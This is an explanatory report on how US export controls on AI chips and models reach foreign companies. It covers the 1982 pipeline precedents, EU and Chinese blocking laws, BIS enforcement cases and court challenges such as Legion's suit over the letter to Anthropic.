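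The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R.* (1982) argued that goods have no nationality. It also objected that Washington was forcing European companies to join an American boycott, although American law forbade American companies to take part in other countries' boycotts.

### Geophones from the Netherlands

Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones (instruments that detect ground vibrations) for delivery to the Soviet Union. It then said the June embargo prevented it from delivering. The buyer sued in The Hague.

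On 17 September 1982 the District Court ordered Sensor to deliver. According to *Obligations of international companies* (1993), a report for the Institut de Droit International, the judge considered the grounds on which the United States might claim jurisdiction. The nationality principle did not apply because Sensor was a Dutch company, whoever owned its shares. The protective principle did not apply because shipping geophones from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union would not directly harm the United States. The embargo therefore did not excuse Sensor from performing its contract.

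The court could not protect Sensor from punishment in the United States. The embargo ended eight weeks later, before anyone had to settle which country's law would prevail.

### Dresser's compressors

Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, had contracted to make 21 compressors for the pipeline, using technology it had licensed from its parent in 1976. On 23 August 1982 the French government requisitioned the company's services and ordered it to finish and deliver the compressors, under threat of criminal penalties. Dresser sued in Washington the same day to stop the Commerce Department from punishing it for obeying the French order.

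Judge Thomas Flannery cleared the way for penalties, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties*. Dresser France held the shipment back for three days while diplomats talked, according to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. On 26 August, dockers loaded three compressors onto the Soviet freighter *Borodine* while French police supervised.

Two hours after the ship sailed, the Commerce Department asked for an order cutting Dresser France off from all American goods and technology (Appleton 1984, *Dresser Industries*). It got the order that day. Similar orders followed against companies in France, Italy, Britain and West Germany. Britain had ordered four companies to deliver. Commerce soon narrowed the American orders to oil and gas equipment, partly to spare the Scottish turbine maker John Brown. An American official quoted in Papers Past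 feared that a full order "could destroy the firm, and the British are good allies".

Dresser argued that a French order had compelled it. The government answered that the company had not shown that it tried to get out of the order, and that it had encouraged France to issue it. Dresser also pointed to international law, but the Commerce official who heard its appeal ruled that such a challenge was outside his jurisdiction. In November Judge Flannery had some doubt about the penalty's lawfulness and the government's answer on compulsion, but he refused an injunction because he was unwilling to take from the President a means of influencing Soviet behaviour in Poland.

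A judge may therefore partly agree with a company that sues early, on favourable facts, and still let the penalty stand. Dresser's conduct towards the French government also gave Commerce an argument it would not otherwise have had.

### How the quarrel ended

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, and Commerce revoked its penalties. Reagan announced a "substantial agreement" with the Europeans on limiting credit to the Soviet Union. Three hours later the French Foreign Ministry said France was not a party to it, according to *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow, 1983).

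By then the sanctions were causing commercial and diplomatic problems. Perlow reports the Commerce Secretary's estimate that the penalties would cost each of four European companies $75 million to $600 million in lost sales over three years, and American companies about $600 million. According to *Obligations of international companies*, the new Secretary of State found that allies raised the pipeline first whenever he tried to discuss anything else.

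The European cases are weaker precedents for AI chips than they look. Washington imposed the pipeline controls for foreign policy reasons and never claimed that compressors endangered its security. It does make that claim about chips. A Dutch judge today could repeat most of the Sensor ruling on nationality, but would have to take the protective principle much more seriously.

### Laws that forbid obedience

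With a blocking statute, a government does not have to issue orders one company at a time. Britain passed one in 1980, after American antitrust suits over an alleged uranium cartel. It let a minister forbid companies to hand over evidence to American authorities, and let British defendants recover part of the damages they had paid in American antitrust cases, according to the case note *Dresser Industries, Inc. v. Baldridge* (1983). Ministers used the same act to order the turbine deliveries in 1982.

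The European Union adopted Regulation 2271/96 in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and updated it in 2018 when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal. EU companies and residents may not comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, whether actively or by deliberately failing to act. They must tell the European Commission within 30 days if a listed law affects their interests. Courts in the EU may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and a company that loses money because someone applied a listed law can sue to recover the loss.

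The EU blocking regulation does not help a European data centre facing BIS's November rule, because its 2018 annex covers American laws on Cuba and Iran but not ECRA or the EAR. The Commission could propose adding them, but a French cloud company that needs Nvidia's next chips might oppose the change.

Obeying such a statute can be hard for a company that does a lot of business in the United States. The Deutsche Telekom group, which earned about half its revenue there, supplied phone and internet services to the German branch of Bank Melli Iran through a German subsidiary. The United States put the bank back under sanctions in November 2018, and within days the subsidiary gave notice to end the contracts without stating a reason. The bank sued in Hamburg, and the German judges referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

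In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the court held that the ban on compliance applies even if no American official has contacted the company. A company may still end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with a listed law, it has to prove that it ended the contract for another reason.

The court then softened this by requiring a national judge, before cancelling the termination, to consider whether that would be disproportionate, weighing the regulation's aims against the losses the company would suffer. It counts against the company if it never asked the Commission for permission to comply with the foreign law, which the regulation allows where refusing to comply would seriously damage the company's interests.

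So a company can break the EU's blocking statute, argue that obeying it would have cost too much, and possibly win. Companies also have a financial reason to follow US law instead, because the fine for breaking the statute in Germany is at most €500,000, far less than the loss of half a group's revenue.

### China's blocking rules

China's Ministry of Commerce issued its own blocking rules in January 2021. They cover foreign measures that improperly stop Chinese people and companies from doing normal business with a third country. A Chinese company must report such a measure within 30 days, and the ministry can then forbid compliance. If someone complies anyway and harms a Chinese company, that company can sue them in a Chinese court.

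These rules fit the November rule well, because it stops Chinese-owned customers from renting computing power from Malaysians, but they fit BIS's ban on shipping an H200 directly to Shanghai poorly, because no third country is involved.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 goes further. Article 12 forbids any organisation or individual to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign country's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations, and it lets the victims sue. The ministry does not have to issue an order first. In March 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, added detailed provisions under which officials can summon a company that carries out such measures and order it to correct its conduct.

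A BIS rule that singles out customers because their parent company is in China could easily count as "discriminatory". If the Malaysian company refuses the Singapore firm and gives BIS as the reason, the Beijing parent has at least an arguable claim. The Malaysian company can ignore a Chinese judgment if it has no business in China, but not if it buys its transformers and cooling equipment there on credit or has staff in Shanghai.

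Companies could reduce the risk by saying less about why they turn customers away. An email that reads "we cannot serve you because of US law" gives the customer useful evidence, while a decision to sell the capacity to someone else is much harder to challenge. Saying less is hard to reconcile with BIS's rule, under which data centres are expected to investigate who owns their customers and keep the results.

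### Beijing's own long reach

On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce adopted American export-control methods that it had long condemned. Its Announcement No. 61 covered rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and some chipmaking materials. China dominates the processing of these metals.

The first rule China borrowed from the United States was a de minimis rule. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and materials made outside China if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of their value. The usual American threshold is 25 per cent. For a magnet that sells for $50, five cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium would be enough to require a licence.

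The second was a direct product rule. The same goods would need a licence if their maker had used Chinese technology for mining, separating or processing rare earths or for making magnets, even if the goods contained no Chinese metal. The announcement also included an equivalent of the Affiliates Rule, which BIS had issued ten days earlier. The ministry would generally refuse exports to companies on its control lists and to subsidiaries in which those companies held 50 per cent or more.

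The Chinese rule also singled out AI. Applications would get case-by-case review if the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, for advanced memory, or for AI research with possible military uses. A factory in Taiwan could then have needed China's approval for a magnet inside a machine and US approval for the chip the machine made, though the two requirements would seldom have conflicted.

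The rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025. On 7 November, after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce, the ministry suspended them for a year. The truce now runs to 10 January 2027, so the Chinese rules should still be on hold, but a magnet maker would be wise to check the ministry's latest notice before shipping. The suspension did not cover the licences that China introduced in April 2025 for exports of seven rare earths from its own territory.

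China also controls the export of AI technology. In August 2020 it added technology for personalised recommendations and for some speech and text systems to its list of restricted exports, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. In January 2026 the ministry announced that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with its export rules. Chinese developers have meanwhile continued to publish model weights for anyone to download. The Singapore firm in the example would be sending its own weights into China, which China's export controls don't cover, but its Beijing parent might need permission to send training methods to Singapore.

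### How governments answered in 2026

The June letter to Anthropic drew the sharpest response. At a G7 lunch that month with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would damage American AI companies as well as the economies relying on them, according to Mondaq. Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian offices that sued over the letter, claims that losing the models in Canada significantly hurt its business (Mondaq, 2026).

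Macron's warning has a precedent from the Kennedy years, when Washington got West German companies to cancel sales of wide pipe to the Soviet Union. George Ball, then a senior State Department official, later recalled the Soviet ambassador thanking him because the ban had forced the Soviets to build their own pipe mills. Perlow tells the story in a footnote.

Replacing American AI would be harder than replacing pipe. The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced models, according to Mondaq, and American models underlie more than a third of the national AI projects that start from open models. Singapore's national model now builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If a government moves from an American model to a downloadable Chinese one, the United States can no longer cut off its access, since nobody can withdraw a file it already holds, but it still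 depends on others for the next version.

Malaysia has moved closer to the US position. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reported. The disclosures would let Malaysia spot a data centre that uses far more power than its declared chips need. They could also help Malaysian buyers' licence applications and make the import restrictions threatened in the November rule less likely.

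The Netherlands and Japan have tried to license their chipmaking equipment exports themselves. In 2023 BIS claimed control over some older machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which supplies most of the world's chip-printing equipment. The Dutch government extended its own licence requirement to those machines in September 2024, and ASML then applied to it instead of the US government. Japan put 23 types of chipmaking equipment under its own controls in 2023, without naming China. BIS in turn exempted both countries from its December 2024 rule on foreign-made machines.

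The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would put that bargain at risk. It would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment and extend American law to their companies if they did not. Judging by their actions in 2023 and 2024, both governments would probably object more to losing the power to decide than to tighter limits. A Dutch minister who refuses a licence answers to the Dutch parliament, and ASML can challenge the refusal in a Dutch court.

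### What a company caught in the middle can do

Suppose the Malaysian company had signed a contract with the Singapore firm in 2025, before the rule, and had an office in Shanghai. BIS requires it to have a licence by 17 February 2027. If the company cuts off the service, the Beijing parent may sue it in China under Article 12.

The company's best first step is to apply for the licence, because a licence would remove the conflict. In applying, it will give BIS a good deal of information about the customer, and BIS may not answer before the deadline. The company could pause the service while it waits, but the customer may treat that as a breach.

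A company can also ask the other government for a waiver. The EU and Chinese blocking rules both have a procedure for this, but China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law provides none for Article 12. Applying to Beijing amounts to stating in writing that the company intends to follow American law. Even a refusal has some value as the kind of evidence Dresser lacked when it claimed compulsion.

Withdrawing becomes expensive once the contract is signed. At an assumed two dollars an hour for each chip, 1,000 H100s bring in about $17.5 million a year, and the customer may also claim damages. Cutting the service to 757 chips would preserve three-quarters of the income and keep it under BIS's threshold, though the 50 per cent test might still apply. But a Chinese court could see the cut itself as carrying out the American measure.

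Restructuring takes longest and can go badly wrong. The company could close its Shanghai office, which would leave a Chinese court little to seize, or sell the data centre to an owner with no plans to buy American chips again. The new owner would still have to get a licence, but would have less reason to fear BIS.

Governments can also become involved, as they did with the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, was on the Entity List, and the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 threatened to extend the restrictions to Nexperia. American officials had told the Dutch that the Chinese chief executive would probably have to go before they could exempt the company, according to court papers. The day after BIS released the rule, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions, citing its own concerns about the company's management, and an Amsterdam court soon suspended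 the chief executive. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and European carmakers warned that they would run out of parts. The Dutch suspended their order in November, by which time BIS had also suspended the Affiliates Rule.

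## Enforcing a control against a company abroad

American officials can't go into the data centre in Johor and disconnect the chips, so they have to use what they can reach, such as the company's suppliers, its next order, its money in American banks and its managers when they travel.

### Making suppliers ask the questions

Most of Nvidia's data-centre chips reach their users through server makers, distributors and cloud companies. Tom's Hardware describes this as a problem for rules that depend on who the final user is. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing its chips had been smuggled into China by "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything.

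BIS therefore makes each seller check its buyer, as the November 2026 rule does for server makers. Suppliers also check when no rule requires it. In 2024, Nvidia reportedly asked Super Micro and Dell to audit their customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that those customers still had the servers they had bought (Fortune, 2025).

A supplier can also cut off a company long before the government restricts it. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to a joint statement from the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months later. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) warns that a company can lose its only source of chips this way without any official notice.

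### How BIS proves knowledge

BIS can fine a company for most unlicensed exports without proving that the company knew it was breaking the rules. But some licence requirements apply only to a seller who knows certain facts, and servicing an item while knowing that someone exported it unlawfully is a separate violation. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully.

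The EAR let BIS infer knowledge from evidence that someone consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. If a sales manager tells staff never to ask who will use the servers, BIS can use that instruction as evidence against the company.

BIS had clear evidence that the American hard-drive maker Seagate knew it was dealing with Huawei. Between August 2020 and September 2021, Seagate sold Huawei more than 7.4 million foreign-made drives, worth about $1.1 billion. The drives needed licences under the Huawei direct product rule if Seagate knew that Huawei was a party to the deal. Seagate had signed an agreement naming it Huawei's "strategic supplier", and its only two competitors had publicly stopped selling to Huawei, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023).

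Lambda Research, a small American maker of optical design software, was less brazen. Its managers had read news reports that Huawei's Japanese unit was on the Entity List. They looked at press releases and at whether competitors were still selling, but did not ask a lawyer until April 2025. BIS alleged 66 violations, which Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) itemises:

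- 47 automatic software updates to Huawei Japan
- 7 automatic updates to SiCarrier, a Chinese company that BIS had listed after Lambda licensed the software to it
- 5 exports to Huawei Japan of USB keys that unlocked the software
- 6 maintenance subscriptions for Huawei Japan
- 1 sale to a Chinese university laboratory without a required statement from the buyer

The software was ordinary enough that exporting it to most customers required no licence. BIS counted each update as a new export, even though the updates required no action by Lambda's staff.

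A customer's silence alone does not amount to knowledge, and a seller with no reason for suspicion can usually take a buyer at its word. But suppose a firm founded last month orders 300 servers for a site in Johor and won't say who will use them. BIS calls the size of the order and the age of the firm red flags, and the seller has to resolve them before shipping. If it ships anyway, BIS can treat the unanswered question as evidence that the seller preferred not to know. The November rule makes this easier for BIS because the seller is presumed to have knowledge when a data centre won't explain how it checks its customers.

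Companies also can't plead ignorance once the government has written to them. Mondaq reports that BIS sent Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, an is-informed letter about the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in September 2020. The company then shipped machines to China through its Korean subsidiary in 2021 and 2022. The same issue has come up over Megaspeed. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia says it did not know of any smuggling, and that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce letters that would show what officials had told the company.

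### Checking the building

The Bureau of Industry and Security made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after delivery. Officers based at American embassies and consulates carried out most of the checks.

These visits need the host government's consent. Under a 2022 policy, BIS gave a government 60 days to allow a check before putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes sellers get a signed statement from the company before shipping certain goods. After another 60 days without a check, BIS could start moving the company to the Entity List. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that in October 2024 BIS added several companies to the Entity List that had not cooperated after going on the Unverified List. The policy penalizes a company for its government's refusal, which gives the company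 a reason to lobby that government.

BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore on 24 June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive. The American statement describes a joint check with Singaporean law enforcement. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, calls the check voluntary and stresses that the police were pursuing their own case, opened four months earlier.

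An inspector who visited the company in Johor would probably find nothing wrong. All 2,500 chips would be in the racks where the company said they would be, and the forbidden use would happen through a remote login. To detect it, the inspector would have to ask for contracts and usage records, which the company could refuse to provide.

### Fines, and the discount for owning up

The law lets BIS fine a company up to twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum for each violation if that is higher. Under BIS's guidelines, the starting point for the fine is no more than half the transaction's value if the case is not egregious and the company reports the violation voluntarily.

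| Company | Unlicensed sales | Civil penalty | Penalty as share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | $1,105 million | $300 million | 27% |
| Applied Materials (February 2026) | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
| Bosch (June 2026) | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |

Bosch, the German engineering company, had sold Huawei foreign-made sensors and car software. It reported itself and cooperated, according to *News and Updates* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that Bosch was the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy. BIS reckoned that Seagate's fine was more than twice the profit on its sales, though the fine looks lenient as a percentage.

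A company may pay an announced penalty over several years, or never have to pay it. Seagate is paying its $300 million fine in quarterly instalments of $15 million over five years, starting in October 2023, according to AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei*. If it has kept to the schedule, it had paid $195 million by December 2026. Lambda's penalty in October 2026 was $2 million, but BIS suspended payment for a year and will waive it if Lambda trains staff, audits itself and commits no further violations.

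BIS has also fined a foreign company for moving goods within another foreign country. The German firm Exyte agreed in January 2026 to pay a $1.5 million penalty for transfers to SMIC within China, according to The Volkov Law Group's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers*. Of these cases, this is the closest to the rental in Johor, though Exyte's customer received the goods.

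It is unclear how BIS would value the rental. A year's rent for 1,000 H100s is about $17.5 million at two dollars per chip per hour, so the maximum penalty, at twice that value, would be $35 million. If BIS valued the chips instead, on its theory that the rental transfers them, the maximum would be about $60 million at an assumed $30,000 each. A Malaysian court would be unlikely to collect the money for the US government. A foreign company with no American assets settles mainly to keep buying American goods.

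### Cutting off the next order

BIS can issue a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in anything subject to the EAR and bars others from supplying it. It often suspends the order as part of a settlement, as it did for five years with Seagate, to give the company a reason to comply.

In April 2018, BIS activated a suspended denial order against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE after concluding that the company had lied about disciplining staff over earlier violations. Within weeks ZTE had stopped its main operations because it could no longer buy American parts. President Trump intervened, and BIS lifted the order after ZTE paid another $1 billion and replaced its board.

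A denial order usually punishes a violation. To add a company to the Entity List, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury needs only reasonable grounds to think that the company threatens American security or foreign policy. That lower standard made Megaspeed a natural candidate for the list, because nobody had charged it with a crime, the company said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no proof of smuggling.

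BIS listed Megaspeed and six linked companies on 23 November 2026, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Three of the seven are based in Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. All seven now need a licence for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes that it will refuse.

Critics in Congress asked why the listing took so long. Commerce had opened its investigation in 2024, and Senator Cotton's office had asked it in an October 2025 letter to look into Megaspeed's ownership. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the department of delaying despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Politics is a more plausible explanation for the delay than secrecy. Investigators sometimes put off a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed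 had known about the investigation since the June 2025 visit. BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and it held back listings for more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek, while the administration tried to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

The critics also disputed how much the listing does. BIS left out Footnote 4, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would therefore barely affect Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips, because a Taiwanese factory makes most of them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* is more convincing on the most advanced chips, because the advanced computing rule already covers those worldwide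 and the listing replaces case-by-case review with a presumption of denial. McGuire is right about weaker foreign-made chips.

The listing may also affect equipment Megaspeed already has. If BIS treats software updates as it did in Lambda's case, a supplier risks a new violation each time it sends a licensed update to Megaspeed's servers.

### Threatening the host country

The November rule extends the pressure to governments. Places that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and additions to the Entity List. Greenberg Traurig adds that BIS could downgrade the country's status under the EAR or issue temporary export bans against the foreign companies and people involved. Import restrictions would need a law other than ECRA, which covers exports. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act is the most likely, since BIS already runs investigations under it.

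Singapore shows how hard it is to say what counts as tolerating evasion. Its ministry stated on 12 November 2026 that the country "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". But between February 2025 and July 2026 Singapore had charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud over the purchase of servers, which carries up to 20 years in prison. It also complained that it had repeatedly asked American officials to help get information from Super Micro, an American company, and had received little. If the United States threatened Singapore, it would risk losing the cooperation that got BIS agents into Megaspeed's premises.

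### Prosecution and extradition

The largest chip-smuggling case so far began in New York in March 2026. Prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director of Super Micro, and two other men of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. They face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. By November 2026 the Justice Department had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

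Defendants who stay abroad are harder to bring to court. Extradition treaties generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Malaysia requires a permit to export advanced American AI chips, so secretly trucking them out might meet that test. A Johor director's rental of the chips to the Singapore firm probably would not, because Malaysia allows it.

Prosecutors sometimes charge fraud when the other country has no matching law. Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, in 2018 at American request, in a case about business in Iran. Canada had no matching sanctions, but a Canadian judge let the case go ahead because the United States accused Meng of misleading a bank. The case ended in 2021 in a deal, without a trial. A Malaysian operator that lied to its server supplier about its customers would face a similar risk, especially if its managers travelled.

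Custody is also temporary without a strong local case. Singapore's police took the passport of Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025. Eight months later they concluded that they lacked evidence of an offence over the server declarations, issued a warning for inaccurate answers, and returned the passport. The executive left Singapore the same day. None of the other six people under investigation has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

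### How many chips get through

In a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count the trade directly. The estimate predates most of the recent prosecutions.

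The New York case suggests that the middle of that range is believable. The $2.5 billion in that one alleged scheme would buy about 8,300 eight-chip servers, or 67,000 chips, at an assumed $300,000 per server. By comparison, BIS made 1,786 checks after delivery in a year, covering all the kinds of goods it controls.

Enforcement has grown, but it is hard to say by how much. BIS counts $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. But $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties came from one settlement, with the chip-design software company Cadence. The bureau's 65 convictions in the 2025 fiscal year include a drug conspiracy and a case about false papers for stolen vehicles. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* adds that the government has cut back on training for exporters, which may leave more small companies in Lambda's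 position.

### When the item is a file

Most of these tools depend on the offender needing something more from a supplier. A smuggled server needs spare parts, licensed software and, after a few years, a replacement. But someone in Beijing with a copy of a model's weights needs only computers to run it, and those may be Chinese. Suppliers have nothing left to withhold, and a denial order has little effect on someone who no longer deals in American goods.

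Inspections don't help much with model weights, because an inspector can notice missing servers but can't count copies of a file. The holder can also train the model a little further so that the file no longer matches the original, although specialists may still be able to recognise where it came from.

Prosecutors could still charge the person who sent the weights, if the transfer needed a licence and the person was within their reach. The best evidence would probably be the sender's network logs, which the sender may control. A conviction might deter other employees, but it would not recover the weights. The developer's remaining leverage is that it can refuse to supply its next model, which matters only until the holder can get something as good elsewhere.

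## Challenging a control in court

A company, even a foreign one, can ask an American judge to strike down a control without waiting for BIS to penalise it. The Malaysian company's lawsuit would still be hard to win, because Congress has shielded BIS from most of the claims that people usually bring against federal agencies.

### Who can sue

A plaintiff needs standing, which means a real injury that the government caused and that a ruling could remedy. The Malaysian company should be able to show this easily, because the November rule forces it to apply for a licence, lose the Singapore firm's business or risk a penalty.

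Standing is less obvious for a customer of the company that BIS restricts. On 23 June 2026, Legion LegalTech sued over Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Legion is based in San Jose, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026).

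Commerce had written to Anthropic, and Anthropic had switched the models off, so the government could have blamed Anthropic for Legion's loss. To counter this argument, Legion said in its complaint that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access", as quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Supreme Court had recently helped plaintiffs in this position. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), it let fuel producers challenge the approval of California rules that bound only car makers, because the rules would cut demand for fuel.

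Anthropic had the clearest standing to sue over the letter but did not. Its spokesperson told reporters that the company was "grateful to the administration" for trying to resolve the matter quickly, according to Business Standard. A developer that expects to deal with the Commerce Department for years has good reason to negotiate, whereas Legion needed only the model.

### Eighteen days

The June controls lasted 18 days, and Legion sued a week before they ended. Courts rarely rule that fast. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, a California judge issued a preliminary injunction 17 days after the company sued. The parallel case in Washington took 200 days to reach a ruling, even on an expedited schedule, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

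Legion dropped its claims within days of Lutnick's withdrawal, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July. No court ever ruled on the letter.

If Legion had continued its case, the government would probably have argued that it was moot, meaning that a ruling could no longer change anything. But a defendant can't end a lawsuit just by stopping the conduct if it may start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), an American had sued over being on the No Fly List. The government removed him and declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the case was not moot, because the declaration did not rule out listing him again for the same behaviour.

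Legion could have relied on *Fikre*, since Lutnick had cited only the risks "now presented" by the models, which left him free to send another letter. A second exception covers orders that end before a court can review them, but only if the same plaintiff is likely to face another one. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared a similar letter to OpenAI. That prospect would have helped Legion only if it also depended on OpenAI's models.

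So Legion had a fair legal chance of continuing its case, but little reason to do so. It had its model back, and it could not expect damages for the lost days because the government has not agreed to pay them for orders like this one.

### What section 4821 removes

Most people who challenge a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires agencies to invite comments before issuing a rule and lets judges set aside a decision that is unlawful or "arbitrary". A decision is arbitrary if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. Section 4821 of ECRA, which Justia's *Administrative procedure* (2024) reproduces, exempts BIS's work under ECRA from almost all of these rules.

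The exemption from ordinary judicial review dates back at least to the Export Administration Act of 1979. Justia's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000) reproduces the 1979 provision, and a National Academies Press book describes the act as the only major export statute that freed the Commerce Department from such review.

Lawyers would normally challenge the November rule over its undefined terms, its contradictory passages on recommender systems and the lack of public comment beforehand. Because of BIS's exemption, none of these is enough to get a judge to set the rule aside.

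Section 4821 also arguably prevents plaintiffs from relying on the general provision consenting to lawsuits against federal agencies. Plaintiffs avoid this problem by suing an official, on the theory that an official who exceeds their legal authority is not acting for the government. Legion named Lutnick as a defendant.

The main exception is for civil penalties. BIS must offer a company a hearing on the record before fining it, and the Malaysian company could argue there that it never needed a licence. A defendant in a criminal trial can also challenge the rule, within limits. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a case about exports to Bulgaria, the Ninth Circuit upheld the old exemption partly because courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that Commerce had exceeded its powers. But the company could use either route only after doing what BIS forbids.

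### A cotton mill on the Entity List

Courts will not refuse to hear a constitutional claim unless Congress has very clearly barred it. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed a technician after he disclosed that he was gay. The Supreme Court would not review the dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act, but it let him argue that the CIA had violated the Constitution.

Courts can also still conduct ultra vires review, a narrow power to stop an official who plainly acts outside a statute. The leading export case is *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2022. In 2020, Commerce had put Changji Esquel, a cotton-spinning mill in Xinjiang owned by a Hong Kong shirt maker, on the Entity List for allegedly using the forced labour of Uyghurs. The mill denied the accusation.

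ECRA requires Commerce to list foreigners who threaten the United States, under a policy that covers weapons, terrorism, military programmes and infrastructure. The mill argued correctly that forced labour is none of these, but it lost because the court required it to show that Commerce had broken a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. ECRA requires Commerce to list some companies but doesn't forbid it to list others. The statute's catch-all power also helped Commerce, as did the inclusion of human rights among its stated aims.

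The Supreme Court confirmed that this review is narrow in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), where it compared an ultra vires claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

In an ordinary case, the Malaysian company would win if its reading of "in-country transfer" in ECRA were better than BIS's. In an ultra vires case, it would have to show that BIS's reading is plainly wrong. Congress left computing services out of ECRA's definition of an item, but that omission does not itself prohibit BIS from controlling them.

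Section 4813(b) of ECRA, which bars controls on informational materials, gave Legion something closer to a prohibition to rely on. Legion's argument that Fable 5 is such material therefore suited this kind of review, but a judge would have to find that the bar clearly covers a model's answers.

Companies do better in court where the Administrative Procedure Act applies. In January 2021 the Pentagon put the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi on a list of companies it linked to China's military, under a statute that is not exempt from the Act. Part of its evidence was an award that Xiaomi's founder had received for service to the state. A judge in Washington found the evidence too thin and blocked the listing in March, and the Pentagon removed the company in May. The Chinese sensor maker Hesai lost a similar case in 2025, but both companies were entitled to have a judge review whether the evidence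 supported the decision, and the mill was not.

### Notice and a hearing

The Constitution's due process clause generally requires the government to tell people why it is taking something from them and let them respond. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Although the statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, the D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it.

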